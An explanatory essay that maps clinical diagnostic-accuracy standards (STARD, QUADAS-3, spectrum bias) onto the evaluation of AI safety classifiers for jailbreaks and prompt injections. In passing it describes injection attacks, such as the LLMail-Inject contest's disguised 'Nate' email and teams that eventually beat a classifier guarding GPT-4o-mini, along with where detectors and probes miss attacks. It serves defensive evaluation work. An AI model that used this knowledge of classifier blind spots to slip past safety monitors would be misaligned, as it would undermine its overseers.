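# What clinical diagnostic-accuracy standards would require of AI safety classifier evaluations

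## Diagnostic accuracy studies and safety classifier evaluations

A safety classifier is a model, or a small component attached to one, that labels a prompt, a response or a whole exchange as an attack, as harmful or as acceptable. Researchers also call these classifiers guard models or detectors. AI companies run them alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Many target jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Others target prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from what its user asked. Some only screen for harmful content.

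Evaluators test a safety classifier by running it on prompts whose correct labels they have established by other means, then counting how often its output matches those labels. Medical researchers test blood tests and scans the same way, in what they call diagnostic accuracy studies, and they have found many ways in which the resulting percentages mislead. Since 2003 they have written those lessons into reporting standards and appraisal tools. Most of the lessons concern how to collect and count cases, and very little of that advice depends on the cases being patients.

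### Safety classifiers and their published results

Developers can build a classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on labelled examples until it returns a verdict. These classifiers vary widely in size. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes one with 184 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion and answers only "safe" or "unsafe", according to the comparison of guard models in *Exstill* (2026).

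Developers can also give a general model a written policy and ask it to judge a text against that policy. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this approach on prompt injection by having sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, classify 18,350 test web pages. OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better.

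A probe is much smaller than either. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that combines probes with fine-tuned classifiers.

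An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it. For the same system, Cunningham and colleagues moved to an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together, because they found that some harmful answers look harmless without the prompt. They also arranged their classifiers in two stages. The first stage uses little compute and screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage, which is the only one that can block anything. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The final version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

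Developers publish their results in many forms, and a detection rate is the easiest to quote. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for its model Claude Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around the existing safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the technique is now "blocked in over 99% of cases", but does not give the number of cases or explain how they differed. It also says that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding, but gives no rate. When Anthropic later loosened its biology safeguards, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported a cut of about 85% in "fallbacks", the cases in which a weaker model takes over the query. Readers cannot convert this relative change into a false positive rate without knowing the starting point.

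Research papers tend to report F1 or accuracy, both explained below. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports, with 95% confidence intervals, how often the model refuses to help when attacked with known jailbreaks. These figures look like detection rates, but OpenAI ran the test with its production classifiers switched off, so they reflect the model's own training.

### A diagnostic accuracy study in one table

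*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard vocabulary. The index test is the test under evaluation. The target condition is the disease it should detect, and the reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a patient has it. In a diagnostic accuracy study, researchers apply both the index test and the reference standard and compare the results.

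Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 prompts. Human reviewers label each one, 100 as attacks and 900 as benign. These labels are the reference standard. The researcher then runs a safety classifier, the index test, on all 1,000.

| | Attack, according to reviewers | Benign, according to reviewers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
| Classifier passes | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
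| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of attacks that the classifier flags (90/100, or 90%). Machine-learning papers call it recall, and product announcements call it the detection rate. Specificity is the share of benign prompts that the classifier passes (855/900, or 95%). The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags (45/900, or 5%).

Positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged prompt is really an attack, which is what a person reviewing that prompt wants to know. Here 90 of the 135 flagged prompts are attacks, so the positive predictive value, called precision in machine learning, is 67%. It depends on prevalence, the share of attacks among all the prompts, which is 10% in this invented set.

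Likelihood ratios make that dependence easy to calculate. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Here it is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the classifier is 18 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign prompt. Multiplying the odds of an attack before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. The set holds 100 attacks and 900 benign prompts, so the odds start at 1 to 9. A flag raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is the 67% in the table. For a prompt that the classifier passes, the multiplier is the negative likelihood ratio, which is the share of attacks missed divided by specificity. Here it is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 86.

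Suppose the same classifier, with the same sensitivity and specificity, runs on traffic in which one prompt in 1,000 is an attack. The odds that a prompt is an attack start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them to 18 to 999. Under 2% of flagged prompts are attacks, with about 55 false alarms for every attack caught. The classifier's error rates are unchanged, but there are far more benign prompts for each attack, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags.

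The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same on the traffic as on the test set, but often they are not. Bossuyt and colleagues describe it as well established that neither is a fixed property of a test. Both vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how researchers define the reference standard.

Two summary scores are common in classifier papers. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here (90 + 855)/1,000, or 94.5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 77% in the example. Because F1 leaves out the 855 true negatives, it can produce odd rankings. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) compares several detectors with a rule that flags every prompt as malicious. Attacks made up 66% of the test set, so the rule scored an F1 of 79.5%. This was higher than the 77.9% scored by the paper's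 own fine-tuned classifier, which raised few false alarms but missed many attacks of a type withheld from its training.

A detection rate means little on its own. In the same comparison, a public classifier from the company deepset caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 79%. Its positive likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a flag hardly changes the odds that a prompt is an attack. *Semalith v1.4* reports that PromptGuard-2-86M, a small injection detector, had a sensitivity close to 100% on test sets rich in injections but flagged 96% of the benign requests in a set of tasks for AI agents. That figure comes from the maker of a competing classifier, though the pattern matches the deepset result.

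Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an input is flagged. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more benign prompts. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for Fable 5 to trigger on many requests that were probably benign so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it calls this a "safety margin". A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

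Classifiers with similarly high AUCs can perform quite differently at the threshold used in deployment. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested detectors on 150 prompt injections and 150 benign queries. Gemma4-8B had an AUC of 0.973 and caught 87% of attacks with its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate. The best models had only slightly higher AUCs, from 0.996 to 0.998, but three models caught between 96% and 99% of attacks at the same false positive rate. The AUC averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that no company would use because the classifier would block half of all ordinary users.

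### Clinical terms and their counterparts

Each role in a diagnostic accuracy study has a counterpart in a classifier evaluation, although some of the pairs fit better than others.

| Clinical study | Classifier evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | A prompt, a response or a whole exchange |
| Index test | The classifier, at a stated version and threshold |
| Target condition | A defined kind of attack or harmful output |
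| Reference standard | A human label, or the verdict of an LLM judge |
| Disease severity | How explicit a harmful request is, or how difficult an attack is to detect |
| Alternative diagnosis | A benign prompt that resembles an attack |
| Triage test | The cheap first stage of a two-stage system |
| Treatment or further testing | Refusal, escalation, or a hand-over to a weaker model |

The concept of an index test, the test being evaluated, applies almost exactly to a safety classifier, provided that the evaluator names the classifier's version and threshold. A classifier run at two thresholds produces two different two-by-two tables of results, much as a blood test does with two cut-offs.

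In safety classifier evaluations, the counterpart of the reference standard is less reliable. An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether a prompt or output counts as harmful, or whether an attack succeeded. In one part of *BrowseSafe++*, for instance, GPT-5.4 decided whether an AI agent had followed an injected instruction. Such a judge is itself a classifier with its own error rate, and its decisions are usually less reliable than those of a pathologist examining a biopsy.

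Alternative diagnoses matter because a test rarely has to distinguish sick people from healthy ones. A test for heart attacks, for example, has to distinguish them from other causes of chest pain. The equivalent for a safety classifier is a benign prompt that contains suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several guard models on NotInject, a set of such prompts, and grouped the results by the number of trigger words. Granite flagged 1.77% of the benign prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none in any group. An evaluation that used small talk for its benign prompts would not have shown this difference.

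Severity transfers least well from clinical studies to classifier evaluations. Advanced disease is usually both worse for the patient and easier to detect, so clinical researchers can often treat the two as one scale. More dangerous attacks, however, are not always easier to detect. A blunt request for ransomware is dangerous and easy to flag, while a skilled jailbreak may unlock the same help in a form that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and combines how much capability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone can find it. None of the four measures how hard the prompt is for a classifier to detect. An evaluator who wants the equivalent of a clinical severity table therefore has to describe both how harmful the attacks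 are and how hard they are to detect.

Attackers who rewrite a prompt until it passes have no close clinical counterpart at all.

### STARD, STARD-AI and QUADAS-3

Bad reporting prompted the first of the standards. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* describes how, in the years before 2003, published studies left out so much that readers often could not judge whether the results were valid. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors issued STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, which two dozen journals printed. It had a checklist of 25 items and a diagram for tracking patients through a study. The group chose items that would help readers judge the potential for bias and decide whether the findings applied to their own patients.

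The 2015 revision, STARD 2015, has 30 items, arranged in the order of a scientific paper. They include how the researchers found their participants, how they chose the cut-off, and the full two-by-two table. The revision added items on the intended use of the test and the planned sample size. The group also asked authors to state their hypotheses in advance, because Bossuyt and colleagues thought that not having a hypothesis invited "generous interpretation" of the results.

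AI tests raised further questions, such as those about training data, that the general list did not cover. In September 2025, Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published an extension, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, and the team counts 18 items as new or modified. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has 40 numbered items. The additions cover where the data came from, who labelled them, how the developers trained and tested the algorithm, and whether the test data resemble the population in which the test will be used. The team wrote the guideline for medical AI, such as software that interprets scans, but all of these questions also apply to safety classifiers.

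Publishing a checklist does not ensure that authors follow it. Evaluations after 2003 found that studies reported an average of 1.4 more checklist items than before, a real but small improvement. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Only five of the studies mentioned STARD in their methods.

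QUADAS is for reviewers deciding how far to trust a finished study, whereas STARD is for researchers reporting their own. The first version of QUADAS dates from 2003, and Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011) revised it as QUADAS-2. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026) published the current version, *QUADAS-3*, in February. Reviewers first state their question and describe the ideal trial that would answer it. They then judge the risk of bias in four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis.

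For a safety classifier, the participants domain covers how the evaluator collected the prompts. The index test domain covers how the classifier was run, including whether anyone tuned the threshold on the test data. The target condition domain covers the labels and who or what assigned them. For the analysis domain, a reviewer would look for collected prompts that are missing from the final count.

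For the first three domains, reviewers also judge applicability, which is how well the study matches the review question and is separate from bias. A study of English chat prompts may measure sensitivity to English jailbreaks accurately but provide little evidence about a classifier that screens web pages in thirty languages.

QUADAS-3 also judges each estimate separately rather than the study as a whole. This suits classifier papers, which often report a dozen figures from different sets of prompts. A paper's false positive rate may come from a random sample of real traffic while its detection rate comes from attacks its authors wrote, and a single grade for the whole paper would hide that difference.

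Good reporting can let a reader estimate how far bias could have shifted a result, but neither reporting nor careful appraisal removes the bias. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a chapter in a handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, traces biased estimates to shortcomings in how researchers design and conduct a study, and nobody can undo those when writing it up. If the researcher behind the invented table had started with 120 attacks but left out 20 on which the classifier timed out, the published sensitivity would still be 90%. The paper would have to mention the 20 for a reader to work out that the true figure for all 120 lies between 75%, if every timed-out attack would have got through, and 92%, if the classifier would have caught them all.

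## Stating what the classifier must detect, and where

QUADAS-3 reviewers state their question, then describe an ideal test accuracy trial, which is the study that would best answer that question, even if nobody could run it. According to the University of Bristol's page on the tool, this description helps reviewers judge applicability and focuses their assessment of bias. They write it once and compare every real study with it. The official guidance, *QUADAS-3 Explanation and Elaboration* (Davenport, Rutjes and colleagues, 2026), places both steps at the start of a review. Someone evaluating a safety classifier can take the same two steps before collecting any prompts.

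### An ideal trial for an email agent

Suppose a company's staff use an AI agent to handle their email. The agent reads messages and attachments, and the company wants a classifier to screen each one for prompt injections first. The ideal trial might look like this.

| Element | Ideal trial |
|---|---|
| Population | Every message and attachment that the agent opens for 1,000 randomly chosen employees over three months, in the form in which the agent receives it |
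| Index test | The classifier at a named version, with its threshold, input format and settings fixed before the trial |
| Target condition | Text that someone placed in the document to make the agent do something the user did not ask for, whether or not the agent obeys |
| Reference standard | Two security specialists read every document alongside the user's request, without seeing the classifier's score, and ask the sender what any suspicious text was for |
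| Analysis | Every document counts, including those on which the classifier timed out; the evaluator reports errors per document and per task |

Nobody could run this trial, because employees would object to strangers reading their mail and attackers would not answer questions. If one document in 100,000 contained an attack, the specialists would also have to read about ten million documents to find 100 attacks. But an evaluator who plants invented attacks in a public collection of emails can still use the table to state, row by row, how their study differs from the trial.

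Clinical studies also fall well short of the ideal. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026) reviews studies of an antibody stain that detects a mutation in bowel tumours. Using QUADAS-3, the reviewers judged 20 of 28 accuracy estimates to be at high risk of bias because of how researchers had chosen the participants. Some studies had enriched their samples with particular genotypes, much as benchmark makers enrich theirs with attacks. The reviewers also had serious doubts, for 20 estimates, about whether the participants matched the review question.

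The population row specifies the form of the documents because a classifier's verdict on the same words can change with that form. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen injection detectors on the records, lists and confirmations that software tools return to an AI agent. To get benign examples, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, with no attack present. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of these tool outputs. Another, PIGuard, scored a message confirming a password update at 1.00.

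A classifier's settings can also change its results. Sheltron, a detector made for agents, accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu changed this label from "other" to "tool_result", Sheltron's false positive rate on a benchmark of customer-service agents fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. An evaluation that names the classifier but omits this setting has not fully specified the index test.

### Attempted attacks, successful attacks and harmful outputs

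The target condition in the table is an attempted attack, but an evaluator could instead choose a successful attack or a harmful output. A company that wants to find and ban attackers needs to catch attempts, including clumsy ones. A company that only wants to prevent damage may care mainly about attacks that work, but whether an attack works depends on the agent as well as the document. Upgrading to an agent that resists more attacks can therefore change an unchanged classifier's sensitivity to successful attacks.

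*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a public contest in which people tried to make a simulated email assistant send a message that its user had not requested. One successful entry, signed "Nate", reads like a note between colleagues. It asks the reader to send a confirmation to a contact straight away and promises pizza and beer in return. Suppose a classifier lets this email through and the assistant ignores the request. The classifier's result is a false negative if the target condition is an attempted attack, but a true negative if the target condition is a successful attack.

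The contest's totals show how much such cases can change a detection rate. The organisers recorded what the assistant did even when a detector had flagged the email, so they could count the attacks that would have worked. The percentages below come from their counts for the first phase.

| Target condition | Emails that meet it | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contestant submitted the email and the assistant retrieved it | 363,000 | 183,000 | 50% |
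| The email made the assistant use its sending tool | 41,200 | 34,000 | 83% |
| The assistant sent the right content to the right address | 24,400 | 21,400 | 88% |

Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret these counts as showing a trade-off between evading detection and achieving the attack's goal. The totals pool several detectors and apparently include levels with no detector, so no row gives the sensitivity of a single classifier. A vendor could still quote 50% or 88% from the same contest, depending on what it counted as an attack.

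For a classifier that screens chatbots, a harmful output is often the more natural target, because a jailbreak may get past a model's refusal training and still produce a useless answer. Under this definition, the evaluator can label a prompt only after running the model and judging its answer.

The definition also has to say which kinds of diversion count. Some injections try to make an agent run code or send money, while others only change how it answers the user's question, for example by reversing the text. Liu asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false positive rate, the model caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed the answer. Liu's prompt concerned actions, and Liu tried no other wording, so part of the gap may exist because Liu asked the model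 about one target condition and scored it against a broader one.

### Documents, conversations, tasks and users

A classifier's error rate can be much lower per document than per task. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the benign AgentDojo outputs, but an agent that stopped at every flag would have failed to complete 69.1% of the tasks. The tasks involved about 3.5 outputs each, and a single false alarm would have been enough to stop one. If false alarms occurred independently, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would interrupt about 40% of tasks in which the agent opened 50 documents.

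For chatbots, the natural unit may be a conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, but 26% of conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. An evaluator who scored such a conversation message by message would have to decide which message was the attack, and sometimes no single message would qualify.

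The attack success rate can also be much higher when counted by user rather than by email, because a determined attacker tries many times. In the first phase of the contest, fewer than 1% of emails got past the defences and achieved everything the attacker wanted. But on the level where contestants had to steal a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried to get past a text classifier guarding GPT-4o-mini eventually succeeded.

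### Blocking, escalating and alerting

Acceptable error rates depend on what happens after the classifier flags something. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that a prompt blocked by a classifier never reaches the model, whereas a user can sometimes get past a model's own mistaken refusal by rephrasing. If the classifier blocks a harmless prompt, the user therefore loses the whole request.

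A classifier that only escalates cases to a check that uses more compute can acceptably raise far more false alarms than one that refuses exchanges itself. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. Most users whose exchanges were escalated would have noticed nothing, so the probe's false positive rate mattered mainly for how much compute the system used. The probe's misses mattered more, because the second stage never receives an attack that the first stage fails to flag. If a first stage catches 98% of attacks and a second stage catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 93%.

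Kramár and colleagues used a different arrangement, in which a probe classified cases where its score was very low or very high and a larger model classified those in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. An evaluation of this arrangement has to report the accuracy of the combination, since neither component's figures reflect what users would experience.

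If the classifier alerts human reviewers instead, the number of alerts they can read is also a limit. A team that can read 500 alerts a day from a million documents needs a false positive rate below 0.05%, whatever the sensitivity. Enough of those alerts must also be true positives, which depends on prevalence.

### Prevalence and balanced benchmarks

If a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, it catches 950 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign prompts, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Of its 10,940 flags, 8.7% are correct. On a benchmark split evenly between attacks and benign prompts, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

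| Share of prompts that are attacks | Correct flags at 99% specificity | Correct flags at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 49% |
| 8 in 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% barely changes a classifier's score on a balanced benchmark. When one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same improvement cuts false alarms from 9,990 to 999 per million prompts, and about half of the flags are then correct.

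Accuracy and F1 both depend on prevalence, and they can move in opposite directions when it changes. With 99% specificity, the classifier has an accuracy of 97% and an F1 of 0.97 on the balanced benchmark. At one attack per 1,000, its accuracy rises to 99% and its F1 falls to 0.16. A program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9% on that traffic. A classifier can also have a high F1 and still have a high false positive rate on particular kinds of benign prompt. Shire and Kim tested a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data, and it wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related topics. They designed that test to provoke false alarms, so the figure does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic.

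A balanced set is suitable for measuring sensitivity, which requires plenty of attacks, but its precision, F1 and accuracy shouldn't be treated as forecasts of performance on real traffic. If the evaluator reports sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, readers can work out the precision for their own traffic, provided that both rates hold there (sensitivity, too, changes with the mix of attacks).

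### How common attacks are

The best prevalence figures come from the public web. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 as instructions to AI systems; other material, such as tutorials and news articles about injection, can contain the same phrases. The confirmed cases appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. A phrase search misses unusual wording, so the true rate may be higher. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, so an agent's exposure depends heavily on which sites it visits.

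Even this figure depends on the target condition, because many of the instructions came from website owners trying to protect their content or detect AI bots, and an evaluator might not count those as attacks. The instructions also rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with thirteen models, compliance peaked at 8% when the models received plain text and ranged from 0.2% to 1.1% when they also received the page's structure. If those rates held for real agents, fewer than one page in a million would contain a successful injection.

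Prevalence also changes over time. Google (2026), in *AI threats in the wild*, repeated a similar search on several versions of a web archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. The archive leaves out most social media. Neither web survey covers email, where an attacker can pick the recipient, so the company with the email agent would have to sample its own mail.

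For chatbots, published flag rates are a poor substitute for prevalence. The 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues report includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks. But because false alarms cannot outnumber flags, the system's false positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

### Setting an acceptable false positive rate

If *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, the average cost of errors per prompt is:

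*p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a missed attack + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose lowering a classifier's threshold would raise its sensitivity from 85% to 95% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%. At one attack per 1,000 prompts, the change would catch 100 more attacks in every million prompts and add 8,991 false alarms. It is worthwhile only if a missed attack does more harm than about 90 false alarms. At one attack per 100,000 prompts, a missed attack would have to do more harm than about 9,000 false alarms. A company might accept that many false alarms to stop one attack that seeks help with a biological weapon, but probably not to stop a prank that makes its email agent write in verse.

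Developers sometimes make this judgement in a form that is easy to misread. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare. These weights apply to rates, not to individual errors. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts as much as about 100 false alarms, even though the false positive rate has the larger weight.

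They also had to decide which users' false alarms mattered most. The score they used to compare methods gave false alarms on benign cybersecurity questions one twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic. That choice would disadvantage security students and professionals more than other users.

Many evaluations simply set the false positive rate at a round number. Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated their contest's classifiers to stay below 5%, Liu compared detectors at 1%, and Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chats. For an email agent, a 5% rate would interrupt 40% of requests to summarise ten harmless emails, if false alarms were independent. To keep that share to 1%, the company would need a rate of about 0.1% per email.

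A company that sets this limit first may have to reject a classifier that looked good on a benchmark. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo's tool outputs. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught 37.7% in BIPIA and 82.2% in AgentDojo. Liu set the thresholds on the same benign texts used for testing, which favours the detectors, so a company that fixed its thresholds in advance could expect somewhat worse results.

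## Choosing the prompts: spectrum bias

In the 1970s doctors hoped that a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many tumours release, would help them find bowel cancer. In early studies the test separated patients with advanced cancer from healthy people very well. It did much worse on patients with early cancers and on patients with other diseases, some of which also raise levels of the protein. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein discussed the test in a 1978 paper and warned that a study can misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of people, either with the disease or without it.

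Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. It affects the evaluation of a safety classifier if the developer tests the classifier on blatant jailbreaks and small talk, then deploys it on traffic that also contains disguised attacks and programmers' questions about security.

### Errors near the boundary

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the mechanism with diseases defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale. For diabetes, the cut-off is a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement contains some error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 mmol/L, a person whose true level is 7.1 has a 42% chance of a reading below the cut-off, compared with about 2% for a person whose true level is 8.0.

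Leaving out borderline patients therefore lowers both of a test's error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Of those 100, 40 are borderline, as are 100 of the 900 without the disease. A test that errs on 5% of the clear-cut patients and 30% of the borderline ones has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 92%. Without the borderline patients, both figures rise to 95%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues ran simulations that separate this effect from prevalence. In two of them, 20% of people were ill. When everyone's values lay along a single bell curve, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity was 99%.

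They also describe a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection and finds two reports on it.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic | A cross-section of the general population |
| Sensitivity | 97% | 72% |
| Specificity | 97% | 92% |
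| Positive predictive value at 10% prevalence | 78% | 50% |

The doctor could adjust the first report's results for the 10% prevalence in the practice and still be badly wrong, because the test's sensitivity and specificity in the clinic patients do not hold for the doctor's own patients.

Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the name "spectrum effect" because a test's performance naturally varies between groups of people. A study of advanced cancers can accurately measure sensitivity to advanced cancers. The result misleads only when someone applies it to early cancers, which in QUADAS-3 is mainly an applicability problem. "Spectrum bias" is still the more familiar name, and it fits when a figure is published in a way that encourages readers to misapply it.

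### How large the effect is in medicine

Researchers have estimated the size of the effect by comparing studies that evaluated the same test with different designs. They usually start with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. For a classifier that flags 90 of 100 attacks and 45 of 900 benign prompts, the odds of a flag are 9 to 1 for attacks and 1 to 19 for benign prompts, so the ratio is 9 × 19 = 171. The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the diagnostic odds ratio from studies with a design flaw divided by the one from studies without it. A value above 1 means the flawed studies made the test look better.

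Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, analysed 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests. Studies that compared patients known to be ill with a separate control group had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the test set had tripled the odds ratio of the classifier above, the true odds ratio would be 57. If the error were shared equally between the two rates, the classifier's sensitivity would be about 84% instead of 90%, and its false positive rate about 8% instead of 5%.

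Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, examined 487 studies and obtained a larger estimate, 4.9, for those that compared severe cases with healthy controls. This number is often quoted without its confidence interval, 0.6 to 37.3. That range is compatible with the design having an enormous effect, having no effect, or even making tests look somewhat worse. Lijmer and colleagues' estimate is much more precise, but it covers all kinds of separate control groups. The hypothetical reports on the infection test differ by a factor of about 35 on this scale, far more than either average.

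The relative odds ratio can also hide a flaw that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity because, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes, the ratio may stay close to 1. A developer who tested a classifier on attacks that were too easy and benign prompts that were too hard could produce that pattern.

The effect does not always go in the expected direction. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pools studies of software that looks for dying bone in images of the hip. Eight studies with healthy controls gave a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 93%. Four studies with diseased controls, which should have been harder, gave 95% and 96%. The studies tested different software, so the choice of controls may not explain the gap. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that accuracy barely changed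 after excluding four studies with separate control groups, but sensitivity in the remaining five was uncertain and could be anywhere from 59% to 92%.

Selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found a ratio of 0.5 in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test under evaluation, perhaps because doctors refer the patients they are unsure about. Testing a classifier only on prompts that users had complained about might have a similar effect. Separate groups usually inflate measured accuracy, but there is no standard correction, and dividing a published odds ratio by three would not recover the true one.

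### Attacks from one collection, benign prompts from another

In a single-gate study, researchers recruit one group of people, such as everyone who arrives with chest pain, before anyone knows who has the disease. In a multi-gate study, they recruit known cases and known non-cases separately. Many classifier test sets are multi-gate. For the main corpus of PIDS-Bench, for example, Shire and Kim took most of their attacks from three public collections of injections and most of their benign prompts from four collections of ordinary instructions and chats.

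This design is hard to avoid because many public collections contain almost only attacks or only benign text, so how different the two classes look depends on which collections an evaluator combines. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) used one set with 1,272 attacks and no benign examples, another with 339 benign examples and no attacks, and a version of BIPIA with 175,000 attacks and 1,200 benign examples.

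*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) measures how much that decision matters for linear probes on six open models. The probes had to detect when an AI agent had just read injected text. In the usual test, the benign examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations, and the probes had a median AUC of 0.99. When each attack was instead compared with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection, the median AUC fell to 0.87.

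The false positive rates were much worse than one might expect from that AUC. The probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins at their default threshold in applications they had seen in training. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like the attacks, and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Part of the problem was that the probes could use a moment's position in the conversation as a clue to whether it contained an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath added clean twins and harmless look-alikes to the training data, the three rates fell to 17%, 11% and 33%.

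A multi-gate test set can therefore be difficult if its benign examples resemble the attacks. Clinical researchers create the same difficulty when they choose controls with the same symptoms as the cases.

### Benign prompts that resemble attacks

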